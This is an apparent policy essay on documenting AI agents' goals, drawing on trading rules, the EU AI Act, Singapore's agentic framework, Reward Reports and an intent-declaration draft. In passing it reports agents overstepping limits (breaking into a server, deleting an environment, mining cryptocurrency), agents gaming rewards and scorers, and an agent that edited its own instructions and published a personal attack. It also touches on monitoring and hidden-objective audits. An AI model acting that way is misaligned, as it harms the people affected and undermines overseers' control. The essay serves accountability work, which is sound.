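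RTS 6 offers some protection here because firms must monitor all their trading for signs of market manipulation, as well as keep the inventory. Their monitoring system must be able to replay past orders. A regulator could therefore detect manipulation by this algorithm from its orders, without establishing what goal it had learnt, because regulators already know what many forms of manipulation look like.

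### An inventory entry for the refund agent

A shop could borrow the PRA's inventory for its refund agent. Most of the entry would be easy to complete.

| Part of the entry | What the shop could write | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The manager who can remove the agent's access | None, if the manager really has that power |
| Scope and restrictions | Complaints about the shop's own orders, up to a fixed refund limit | The payment system has to enforce the limit |
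| Changes | Each new instruction, connected system and model version | The developer may update the model without telling the shop |
| Strategy | "Resolve complaints quickly, within the returns policy" | This is only the assigned purpose |

The trading model fits the last row least well. In its review, the FCA praised inventories that describe an algorithm's "objective, ie its intended behaviour", as if these were the same thing. For a conventional trading program they nearly are, because programmers have written the steps that lead from the objective to the behaviour. The shop can state its agent's objective but does not know how the agent will choose between paying a customer and explaining the policy.

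An incomplete entry is still useful, because an organisation that cannot describe an agent's strategy can describe the agent's limits and compare them with the action log. OpenAI could have written an accurate entry for the agents in its hacking test, naming the permitted target and the one permitted flaw. Readers would not have predicted the message board or the interest in the scorer from it, but they could have identified any contact with Hugging Face as out of bounds, whatever the agents wanted there.

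Limits are easier to write for trading, however. A trading algorithm decides things like the timing, price and quantity of an order, and a firm can set a maximum for most of them. An agent with a command line can do almost anything a person at a keyboard can, so a list of forbidden actions will always have gaps. A list of permitted actions is safer but removes some of the flexibility that made the agent worth using.

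A company also has to decide what counts as one agent. The PRA expects firms to treat any variation of an algorithm as a new one and to test and approve it separately. ESMA has seen that some firms might lump all their trading strategies together while others claim to have thousands. If every new prompt counted as a new agent, the inventory would be unmanageable, but a single entry for a general assistant would reveal very little. The refund agent has a standing job, so the shop could approve its instructions, tools and model version together and review the entry whenever one of them changed. This would not work for the assistant that broke into a server to book a class, because its user came up with the task that evening.

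ESMA holds a trading firm fully responsible for algorithms it buys from others, and wants the contract to give the firm access to test documents and records, and the power to stop the algorithm without the supplier's consent. A shop that buys in an agent should ask for the same terms, though it may not have the bargaining power to get them. The power to stop the agent matters most, since the shop can use it without understanding the model. Access to documents would help less than it does in trading, because the developer of a language model may not know how it will treat an angry customer, whereas the supplier of a conventional trading algorithm can explain the strategy its programmers wrote.

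## What the EU AI Act and Singapore's guidance require to be written down

European trading rules require a firm to describe a strategy that its own programmers wrote. The EU's AI Act also relies on a written purpose, but it covers systems whose makers cannot spell out every step, and the company that supplies the system states the purpose, not the company that uses it. Singapore's voluntary guidance deals specifically with agents and is mainly for the companies that deploy them.

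### Whose purpose counts

Article 3 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use for which the provider intends it, including the specific context and conditions. The provider, usually the developer, is the company that develops a system or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it to work under its own name. The purpose is whatever the provider has stated in its instructions for use, technical documentation and sales material, so identifying it doesn't require finding out what the provider privately intended.

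An intended purpose is usually broader than an assigned purpose. If a vendor sells an agent for "customer service", that intended purpose covers both a shop that tells the agent to close cases fast and one that tells it to protect the refund budget. The intended and assigned purposes match most closely when a shop builds an agent for its own use, because the shop is then both provider and deployer.

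The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The law firm White & Case (2025) complains that this leaves unclear whose intention counts and whether anyone must state it in advance. The first complaint seems mistaken, since Article 3 names the provider. The second is stronger, because a provider could widen the purpose through later advertising. The term also fits badly when an agent departs from its purpose on its own initiative, as the midnight assistant did when it broke into a server.

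Most of the Act's record-keeping duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products such as lifts, and systems for listed sensitive uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. The refund agent is probably neither. But if the shop also subscribes to a general office assistant and a manager tells it to rank job applicants, that use is recruitment, even if she makes the final choice. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

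### When the deployer changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the provider's obligations. A deployer that changes the purpose of a system that is already high-risk can also become its provider. If the vendor had sold the assistant only for drafting letters and keeping diaries, the shop would become the provider of a recruitment system once the manager used it for recruitment. She might not realise that this had any legal significance. But if the shop let its refund agent hand out vouchers, Article 25 would not apply, because the agent would still not be high-risk.

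The shop would then have to document a system it did not build. Amendments in July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, require the original provider to help by supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing.

None of this applies if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exception is fair to a vendor that never offered a recruitment tool, but it could leave the shop having to document the assistant without any right to the vendor's documents. Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and access it needs, but a vendor that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign such an agreement.

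### Which goals the records reach

The Act's requirements cover the assigned purpose and the trained objective unevenly, and none of them asks anyone to record the pursued goal.

| Provision | Assigned purpose | Trained objective | Pursued goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, on high-risk systems | The provider's intended purpose, but not the deployer's instructions | Yes, if the provider answers precisely | Only indirectly, through test reports and foreseeable unintended outcomes |
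| Annex XI, on general-purpose models | The model's intended uses, in general terms | Yes, in outline | No |
| Article 12, on automatic logs | Only if the log includes instructions | No | Only as evidence of behaviour |
| Article 26, on deployers | Use must follow the provider's instructions, but the deployer need not record its own | No | Only if monitoring reveals it |

Annex IV lists what the provider of a high-risk system must document. The list includes the system's intended purpose and a description of its design, including "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the reasons for the main design choices. This phrase is the Act's closest reference to the trained objective, but it is ambiguous. The assistant's provider could answer "the best match between applicants and jobs", which is what its designers hoped for, or "the ratings that managers gave to past answers", which is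 what training rewarded. Only the second answer would help to explain why the assistant favours applicants who resemble the manager's existing staff.

The provider must also describe foreseeable unintended outcomes, include signed and dated test reports, and explain why its performance measures suit the system. A conscientious provider could warn here that the assistant marks down people with career gaps. However, the Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, so a test that measures only performance shows how often the assistant succeeds and may reveal little about what it pursues when it fails.

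Annex XI requires the developer of a general-purpose model, which companies build into many different products, to answer the same question about optimisation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help demonstrate compliance, provides a form for the answer. In the sample answer, the model first learns to predict the next word. The developer then trains it on a dataset of human preferences "to align the model with human values" and make it more useful.

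The sample does not distinguish between what training rewarded and what the developer hoped to achieve. An investigator would want to know whose preferences the dataset contained and what those people tended to prefer. The form recommends 400 words for the whole training process and 200 for the reasons behind it, so a developer has room to include these details but can easily leave them out.

The EU's AI Office and national authorities can see the answer only if the AI Office requests it and explains why. Companies that build products on the model get the information listed in Annex XII, which includes the tasks the model is meant to perform and the type and origin of its training data, but not what the model optimises for. Under the Code, these companies can ask for more if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the developer should normally respond within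 14 days. A question about rewards could qualify, though the developer might object that the answer is a trade secret.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system operates. The Act prescribes particular fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those fields include when each use began and ended and who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other high-risk systems should record.

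There is no field for a goal or a reason. There is still a good argument for logging an agent's instructions, because a change of intended purpose can count as a substantial modification. Without a record of what the manager asked for, an investigator will struggle to spot such a change in a list of files opened and messages sent.

Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that even using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and notify the authorities. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. High-frequency traders must keep their order records for much longer, and a rejected applicant could easily need more than six months to discover that many others were rejected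 too.

Article 26 does not require the deployer to write down what it told the system to do. The shop could therefore comply fully and still have no record of the purpose it assigned, which is the one piece of information that only the shop can supply.

### The dates, and what the Commission says about agents

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. The dates are fixed and no longer depend on when technical standards are ready. A system already on the market or in service before its date is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards.

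Vendors often change the models and tools behind their agents, so many agents may not stay outside the Act's requirements for long. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that AI systems change frequently and that the AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. Without these guidelines, vendors will find it hard to judge when an update brings new duties.

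Developers of general-purpose models have had to keep documentation since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Also since August 2026, providers have had to design systems that deal with people so that those people know they are talking to AI. This rule already covers the refund agent, and AAIF notes that the Commission's guidance on it lists agents as an example. The guidance also helps to settle who must answer for an agent. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes its description of a deployer as whoever assumes responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how people use it, which "does not necessarily require technical control". A shop therefore could not avoid being the deployer on the grounds that it did not control the model.

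The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category and that the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. It describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in April 2026 that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI.

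### Tasks that arrive after the paperwork

A provider documents a system's purpose before selling it, but a general-purpose agent receives most of its tasks afterwards, as the midnight assistant did. Article 26 of the Act places no duties on the assistant's user, Alice, because people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers under the Act.

Providers might respond that a general-purpose system has no high-risk purpose. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, told CEE Legal Matters that they could argue they had not designed their system for a high-risk use, which is different from failing to prevent one. On this reading, most of the responsibility moves to the deployer. A manager could make the shop legally responsible for a recruitment system by typing one sentence, while the vendor that advertised an assistant for every office task would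 have comparatively few obligations.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), providers cannot avoid the high-risk duties by describing their products vaguely. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat its intended purpose as including them, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, banning use for recruitment in the terms of service will not help a provider whose advertising shows the assistant sorting CVs. Providers have to prepare for the high-risk uses or rule them out in everything they publish.

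This is a good answer to who must keep the records, but it does little to make them informative. "Any office task, including recruitment" may be an accurate statement of purpose, yet it gives an investigator almost nothing to compare the assistant's behaviour with. An entry made when each task arrives would be more useful, but the Act does not clearly require one. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In November 2026, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called them a draft.

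### Purposes in data-protection law

Under data-protection law's principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must also specify why it collects personal data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. This duty falls on whoever decides why and how to use the data, which for an agent will usually be the deployer. It therefore covers part of the agent's assigned purpose, which the AI Act's duties for deployers do not, and it already applies whether or not the system is high-risk.

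The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published *Tech futures*, a report on agents, in January 2026. The report describes its contents as "early thoughts", and the law firm Slaughter and May stresses that it is not formal guidance. One step that another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), recommends in response is to set a specific purpose for each processing activity, rather than defining purposes broadly just because an agent can do many things.

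The Commission's draft guidelines broaden a vendor's intended purpose to cover what its system can foreseeably do. Purpose limitation requires the deployer to keep its own purposes narrow, however capable the agent is. The two approaches are compatible, and together they would give an investigator a list of what the vendor offered and a statement of what the deployer wanted from the system.

The shop might specify that its refund agent uses customers' data to decide whether they are owed a refund, for which it needs the order, payment and returns records. If the agent's log shows that it also read two years of a customer's messages before refunding her, the shop may have a legal problem, whatever the agent was trying to do. Inside Privacy notes that UK law requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant, and limited to what is necessary". The log would also be a clue to the agent's goal,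 because an agent that was only applying the returns policy would have little use for messages showing how easily a customer gets angry.

However, purpose limitation covers only personal data, so it would not have required Amazon to record why Kiro was working on the environment it deleted. It also applies to the organisation's reasons for using data, so it does not cover the agent's trained objective, and it can reveal the pursued goal only through clues like this one.

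### Limits and checkpoints in Singapore

Singapore's IMDA launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance for organisations on deploying agents responsibly. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework applies to every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them, so a shop could use it for a refund agent that would fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules.

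Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* summarises the framework in four steps. An organisation should assess the risks and limit the agent's powers, make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* adds that users should at least know what the agent can do, what data it can reach and what they are responsible for.

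The shop could partly do this for its refund agent by setting a spending cap and naming an owner. It could also name the people responsible for the instruction and the payment connection, require a manager's approval for any refund over £100, and log every refund, approval request and decision. These records would include the assigned purpose only if the shop added it, but they would show what the agent was authorised to do and who authorised it.

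A limit can also produce evidence about which goal the agent is pursuing, if the shop looks at what the agent does near it. Suppose angry customers ask for £150 back and approval takes a day. An agent trying to close cases fast has a reason to offer £99 at once. An agent trying to get high ratings may prefer to request approval, if customers rate a full refund more highly even after a wait. If the agent is only misreading purchase dates, there is no reason to expect its refunds to cluster just below £100. Such a pattern would not be proof, but the shop could find it in ordinary business records, without access to the model.

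On 20 May 2026 IMDA updated the framework with new practices and case studies. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), they cover subjects including multi-agent systems, agents supplied by third parties and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. This bias can make approval records less useful. If a manager approved 200 refunds in ten minutes, the log shows who was formally responsible but is poor evidence that anyone considered them.

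### A rejected applicant and five sets of records

Suppose the shop's office assistant keeps ranking applicants with career gaps low, and one of them complains. The assistant may be choosing people it predicts the manager will approve of. It may have taken the manager's request for "dependable staff" to mean people who have never stopped working. Or it may be treating the gap as missing information and setting the application aside as incomplete. The table assumes that the shop has followed Singapore's framework as well as the law.

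| Records | Binding force | Main readers | What they could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex IV documentation | Binding for recruitment from December 2027 | Regulators | The intended purpose, and perhaps a warning about career gaps |
| General-purpose model documentation | Already binding, with an exemption for some open-source models | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Whether training rewarded human approval |
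| Article 12 logs | Binding for recruitment from December 2027 | The provider or deployer, and regulators | What the assistant read and did, and possibly the manager's wording |
| Data-protection records | Already binding | The shop and the data-protection regulator | Why the shop used applicants' data |
| Records kept under Singapore's framework | Voluntary | The shop, with basic information for users | The assistant's limits, who was responsible and what people approved |

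No single set of records would settle which explanation is right. The model documentation might make the approval explanation more credible, and the manager's wording might support the one about dependability. A log could show that the assistant had marked applications as incomplete. An investigator could then submit the same CVs with the gap filled, or with a sentence explaining it, and compare the rankings. She could run that test without these records, but with them she would know which explanations to test and whether the assistant had changed since it ranked the real applicants.

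These records are hard to collect because the shop holds the manager's instruction, the vendor holds the design documentation and the model's developer holds the training information. Once the high-risk rules apply, a national regulator could in principle obtain all three, going through the AI Office for the training information. The applicant has fewer rights. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO recommends that organisations tell people when an agent contributes to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and allow them to contest it. She could therefore demand that a person review her application, but she would probably never see the records that might explain why the assistant ranked it so low.

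## Reward Reports: documenting what a system is meant to optimise

The AI Act requires a statement of what a high-risk system is designed to optimise for, as one item in a long list. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes devoting a whole document to that question. Developers would state what they reward a system for, how that might go wrong and what would make them revise the design, and they would update the document for as long as the system was in use.

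### Why documents about data and models fall short

Developers already had datasheets, which describe the data a model learned from, and model cards, which describe how well the finished model performs. A model card for a smile detector might show that it makes more mistakes with older faces. Neither has to state what somebody will use the model to achieve. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the same traffic model will suggest different routes depending on whether the navigation system is minimising travel time or fuel.

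Systems also change after release. Even if a developer issued a new model card with every update, the cards would not show why the developer chose a particular learning method, what it expected to happen or what evidence would prove that expectation wrong.

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback, all of which could affect the refund agent. Control feedback occurs within a conversation, when the agent adjusts its reply to what the customer has just written. Behaviour feedback changes the agent itself, for example when the developer retrains it on new ratings. Exogenous feedback changes the agent's environment. If customers learn that angry complaints get refunds, more of them will complain angrily, and the agent will face complaints unlike those in its tests. Nobody can reliably predict this before release, so the document needs revising afterwards.

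An earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), argued that the risks of reinforcement learning come from how the developer specifies the task, and that checking behaviour afterwards is not enough. For example, if finance reverses an agent's bad refunds one at a time, the developer may go on rewarding the agent for the customer ratings that led to them.

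### What a Reward Report asks

| Section | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, and known ways of earning reward without doing what the designers want |
| Institutional interface | Whose interests the system affects, whether it explains its decisions, and how people can contest them |
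| Implementation | How the developer calculates the reward and collects data for retraining |
| Evaluation | The results of tests before release, and how far they predict behaviour in real use |
| System maintenance | When to revisit the document, which events force an earlier revision, and a log of changes with the reasons for them |

The section on optimisation intent covers both what the designers want and the objective the system is trained on. It separates performance metrics, which are mostly part of the reward, from oversight metrics, which people monitor but leave out of the reward. The developer must explain why it left them out. One good reason is that a good score on a measure is weaker evidence that the system is working well once the system has been trained to improve that measure.

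One of the sample reports shows how much a reader can learn from the reward itself. It imagines that California has deployed a controller from Project Flow, a traffic research project, to smooth out stop-and-go traffic near a freeway exit. The controller advises self-driving cars on their speed and lane, and at each step it receives this reward:

v_des − |v_des − v| − α × Σ max(h_max − h_i, 0)

Here v_des is the desired speed of 25 metres per second and v is the actual speed of the traffic. h_i is the gap in seconds between self-driving car i and the vehicle ahead, h_max is the smallest gap allowed without a penalty, set at one second, and α is 0.1. The first term rewards the controller at every step, so it loses all later rewards if a crash ends the simulation. The second term penalises traffic that is too slow or too fast, and the third penalises cars that follow too closely.

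The controller loses 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 points when a car follows half a second behind another, the same as when traffic moves 0.05 metres per second too slowly. As long as nobody crashes, maintaining speed therefore counts for far more than keeping a comfortable gap. A road-safety official might object to that weighting, but could not have learned of it from the stated goal of smoother traffic.

### The BlenderBot 3 report

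In August 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot meant to improve through user feedback. Users could give each message a thumbs up or down, and after a thumbs down they could choose a complaint such as "Rude or Inappropriate". Meta planned to retrain the model on this feedback after filtering out people trying to corrupt it. Gilbert and colleagues wrote a Reward Report for the chatbot with help from its designers.

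The report is most useful for the gaps it exposes. It identifies several possible goals, including keeping up a reasonable conversation and learning from feedback, whose order of priority Meta might change after release. Meta had not published how often it would retrain the model or what would prompt retraining. The only possible trigger the report could suggest was a public scandal like the one over Tay, an earlier chatbot that users had manipulated into posting offensive remarks.

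They also doubted whether the votes measured quality. Users gave a thumbs up to only about 4% of messages from the largest version and marked 1.15% as off-topic. A chatbot retrained on those votes would learn from the few reactions that users recorded. Before release, paid workers tested the chatbot in conversations of only 15 messages, which may reveal little about how it behaves in longer ones.

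One entry in the report lists users' votes as a performance metric, while another says the reward is based on minimising safety risk, and the report does not explain how the two fit together. The entry on how the reward is measured is blank. A forum would most want these details, and outsiders could not fill them in even with the designers' help. In January 2023 the changelog recorded no refinements to the chatbot, so the example tests the template's questions but not the practice of revising the answers.

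### A report for the refund agent

A short version for the refund agent could look like this.

| Entry | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Goal | Resolve complaints quickly, within the returns policy |
| What training rewards | The rating a customer gives after the conversation |
| Expected failure | The agent pays angry customers who have no valid claim, because they rate a refund more highly than a refusal |
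| Oversight metric | The share of refunds that fall outside the policy, calculated separately for angry and calm customers |
| Revision trigger | The share for angry customers is at least 5 percentage points higher in any month, or the developer changes the model |
| Who can demand a review | Finance |

The shop can write every entry except the second, which has to come from the developer. Without that entry, the shop would have less reason to expect the failure in the third entry or to separate angry customers from calm ones.

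Suppose the agent pays 1,000 refunds in a month, 100 to angry customers and 900 to calm ones. Nine of the refunds to angry customers and 18 of those to calm ones fall outside the policy. The rate is 9% for angry customers and 2% for calm ones, and this 7-point gap triggers a revision, even though the overall rate of 2.7% might not worry anyone. Someone other than the agent should decide which customers count as angry, since the agent could otherwise hide the pattern by mislabelling them.

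The trigger would not prove that the agent was working for ratings, since angry customers might, for example, have more orders with missing dates. But the shop would have a prediction that it wrote before the bad refunds and before anyone had a reason to prefer a particular explanation. The shop would also find it hard to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the problem. That is useful to a forum, and it gives the shop's lawyers a reason to want a vague entry on expected failures.

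### Stated intentions and actual rewards

There is little sign that companies have adopted the format. The Reward Reports home page lists no company that uses it and still describes the February 2022 white paper as recently published. A Reward Reports workshop at a reinforcement learning conference was meant to produce more examples. The website is weak evidence, however, because it is out of date and a company could use the template without disclosing it. Lambert, in *Deep RL Course documentation*, argues that the companies running these systems are largely unregulated, so the burden of documenting them falls on the public. The public often cannot see the reward, as the BlenderBot example shows.

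Some developers now publish a different kind of goal record. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out how each company wants its models to behave. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, Lambert ranks such a document high among the things developers could realistically disclose about training with human feedback. He argues that it also reduces OpenAI's legal and regulatory risk, because regulators and users care about what the company intended as well as what appeared in a particular chat.

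A forum can use such a document to tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or a policy. If the document rules the behaviour out, the developer can hardly defend it as intended. If the document allows it, the forum can criticise the policy itself.

But a statement of intended behaviour does not disclose what training rewarded. The refund agent's developer could sincerely publish a rule that the agent should pay only valid claims, while training it on customer ratings. Only knowing about the ratings would help the shop predict the bad refunds. OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack disclosed some actual rewards, including one given to an agent that copied a software library it was supposed to recreate. A statement of intended behaviour could not have included that reward, because OpenAI did not intend it.

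The difference is smaller if a developer uses its published document in training, for instance by having a second model grade answers against it. Even then, training rewards whatever the second model grades highly, which might include answers that only sound compliant. An investigator would want to see a sample of the grades as well as the document.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, add evidence of how a model behaved in tests. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, for example, reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. These results help people infer the goals a model pursues, but a developer can report them without explaining which rewards produced the behaviour.

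### An agent attacks a volunteer

An incident in February 2026 shows what a written record of an agent's character can and cannot explain. According to Willison (2026), an account on the code-sharing site GitHub offered a minor performance improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, in response to a task labelled as suitable for newcomers. The code was clearly AI-generated, and Scott Shambaugh, one of Matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, closed the request to add it. The agent behind the account, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

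*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, reconstructs what happened from GitHub's public records. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the 1,100-word attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but he could not tell from the records whether anyone had told it to attack him. He publicly asked the owner for the history of SOUL.md, a file that defines the agent's personality in plain English.

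The person who deployed the agent, whom Shambaugh calls the operator, then came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they gave the agent very little guidance. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

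The operator released SOUL.md, which The Shamblog reproduces. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. One entry, headed "Don't stand down", urges it to push back against people or AI systems that try to intimidate it. The one firm rule forbids being an "asshole" or leaking private information, and permits everything else. The file also invites the agent to rewrite it, provided it tells the user. Nothing in the file mentions attacking anyone, and Shambaugh found no sign of tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

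He considered three explanations and gave his odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without being directed to | 75% | It researched and wrote too quickly for a person, its style was typical of AI, and it later apologised |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could send the agent messages throughout, and may have made up the file |
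| A person wrote the attack while posing as an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and people do pose as bots |

These are Shambaugh's personal estimates, and he was the target of the attack. But he set out the evidence for and against his preferred explanation, so readers can weigh it differently.

The 75% covers two possible histories of the file. The operator may have written a combative personality and then neglected the agent, or the agent may have become more combative by editing its own instructions. Some lines contain human-looking mistakes, such as "1st ammendment", while others read like AI writing. The operator does not know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech were added to the file. Shambaugh thinks the file is probably a mix of the operator's lines and the agent's additions.

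### What the file settled

If the file is genuine, it shows that an agent could publish a personal attack under fairly ordinary instructions. It would also help explain the behaviour, since the agent had been told not to back down and its code had just been rejected. The agent had posted a copy of the file that matched the operator's, apart from several missing lines at the end. This is weak evidence that the file is genuine, because the operator could also publish on the agent's blog.

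The file does not show that the combative lines caused the attack. Someone could test this by rerunning the agent in a closed copy of GitHub with one line removed at a time, but they would need to know which model had been running. The file also does not record what that model's training had rewarded, and it barely describes the agent's job. The operator's later statement gives the assigned purpose, which was to find and fix bugs in scientific software.

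Shambaugh argues that the exact explanation matters little to the public, because a tool that people can direct to harass someone and an agent that does it unprompted are both dangerous. Both are dangerous, but the fix depends on which explanation is true. If the operator wrote the combative lines, the operator needs to rewrite them. If the agent added them, it should no longer be able to edit its instructions. If the operator ordered the attack, neither change would help much.

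A Reward Report written in advance could have helped with some of this. The operator could easily have foreseen that an agent told not to stand down might argue with maintainers who reject its code, and listed this as an expected failure. The operator could also have counted the posts that named a person, and required a review whenever a maintainer complained or SOUL.md was edited. A dated changelog would have shown when the two disputed lines appeared and probably who added them. Only a log of the operator's private messages to the agent could have shown whether the operator had ordered the attack in one of them.

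The metric would have registered the attack only once it was public. The trigger could still have limited the harm, since the operator kept the agent running for six days afterwards. However, an operator who tells an agent not to ask questions is unlikely to fill in a six-part form. A more realistic option would be software that automatically saved every version of the file, preferably with a third party so that the operator could not alter the history.

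### Objections to writing goals down

Documents like these can become formalities. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) compares them with the environmental impact statements that US law has required for major projects since 1970. Officials assessed projects piecemeal, and the statements came to justify a project's effects instead of holding anyone to account for them. Canada's assessment of government algorithms relies heavily on yes-or-no questions, and Mehta and colleagues fear that it may work as a "bureaucratic rubber stamp". China requires written answers, but two scholars found that one company's description of its algorithm was so general that an outsider could have guessed it.

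The history of impact statements also suggests a remedy. Agencies had to respond to every public comment, which helped to open up their decisions. This can be a heavy burden, since one project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments. Gilbert and colleagues suggest the more manageable option of giving a defined group the power to demand an audit. In the refund case, finance has that power. The 5-point threshold gives it a fixed standard that the shop cannot quietly reinterpret, whereas a promise to "monitor fairness" would give it very little to enforce.

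Mehta and colleagues concede that Reward Reports do not track a system's performance over time. The admission is notable because Gilbert helped to write both papers. They suggest sorting users' feedback by standard measures and using the results in each revision. Standard measures would make systems easier to compare, but a general test of accuracy or toxicity would probably miss refunds that go to the wrong customers.

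Developers can also object that the documents would expose trade secrets. Interconnects notes that the human preference data used in training is often subject to complex contracts with suppliers. Lambert also thinks that the risk and complexity for developers of releasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, would outweigh the benefit to the few researchers able to study them.

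These are fair reasons to withhold the data and the programs, but much weaker reasons to withhold a description. A competitor would learn little from "We reward the agent for customers' ratings", which is what the shop most needs to know. The entry on the expected failure is more sensitive, because customers who read that angry customers get refunds might act on it. The shop could show that entry to auditors and regulators without publishing it. The white paper called for third parties to be able to audit design choices and for people to be able to contest them in court, and neither requires publishing every detail.

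A harder objection to answer is that nobody can list in advance the goals a system will learn. Gilbert and colleagues accept that developers cannot specify everything beforehand, and rely on revision to correct the document. BlenderBot had a few identifiable sources of feedback, whereas a developer may train a general-purpose agent on thousands of tasks, each with its own scoring. The developer could describe the main types of scoring and the cheating it has already found, but may not notice a faulty reward until the agent has learnt to exploit it.

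An oversight metric can still catch bad behaviour when nobody has guessed the motive, but only if somebody thought to measure that kind of harm. ROME's training measurements, for instance, missed the cryptocurrency mining that a firewall caught. Hidden-objective audits can cover more ground, but they often fail to find the hidden objective. Developers and deployers should therefore include some broad triggers, such as any security alert or any complaint from an outsider. The first would have covered ROME and the second MJ Rathbun, without anyone having to predict that a coding agent would mine cryptocurrency or attack a volunteer.

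## The Intent Declaration draft: recording an agent's stated goal before it acts

A Reward Report describes an agent as a whole, and nobody would revise it for every complaint the agent handles. In *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato (2026) proposes a record for each action. Before acting, an agent would have to state its goal, its reasons and its confidence. A tamper-evident log would keep the statement, so that anyone checking the log could tell if an entry had been altered.

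The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its only listed author is Tom Sato of the company MyAuberge K.K. Sato hopes it will become a standards-track specification, and at one point already calls it "the IETF standards-track specification" of the idea. No IETF working group has adopted it, since its file name carries Sato's name where an adopted draft's would carry the IETF's. Version 05, dated 30 June 2026, expires on 30 December unless a new version replaces it.

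### From declaration to execution

Between the agent and the systems it uses, Sato puts a program called the Governing Enforcement Component, in effect a gatekeeper. The process runs as follows:

1. For some classes of agent, the gatekeeper first signs a statement of the outcome the agent expects to reach, after checking that it lies within the agent's authority. A person with a recognised credential has to authorise it.
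2. The agent reasons about its task, looks up which actions are open to it and chooses one.
3. It asks the gatekeeper for that action and sends its declaration in the same request. The gatekeeper rejects any request without one.
4. The gatekeeper checks that the declaration is complete and belongs to this session, then signs it and writes it to the log.
5. The gatekeeper applies the deployer's policy, which allows or refuses the action.
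6. If the policy allows it, the action goes ahead. The gatekeeper logs the result and compares the action it carried out with the one in the declaration.

An agent can also declare that it needs human judgement, in which case the action waits for a person even if the policy would allow it.

The gatekeeper logs the declaration before it applies the policy, so refused requests leave a record too. A shop could see that its refund agent had tried three times to exceed its limit, and what reason the agent gave each time.

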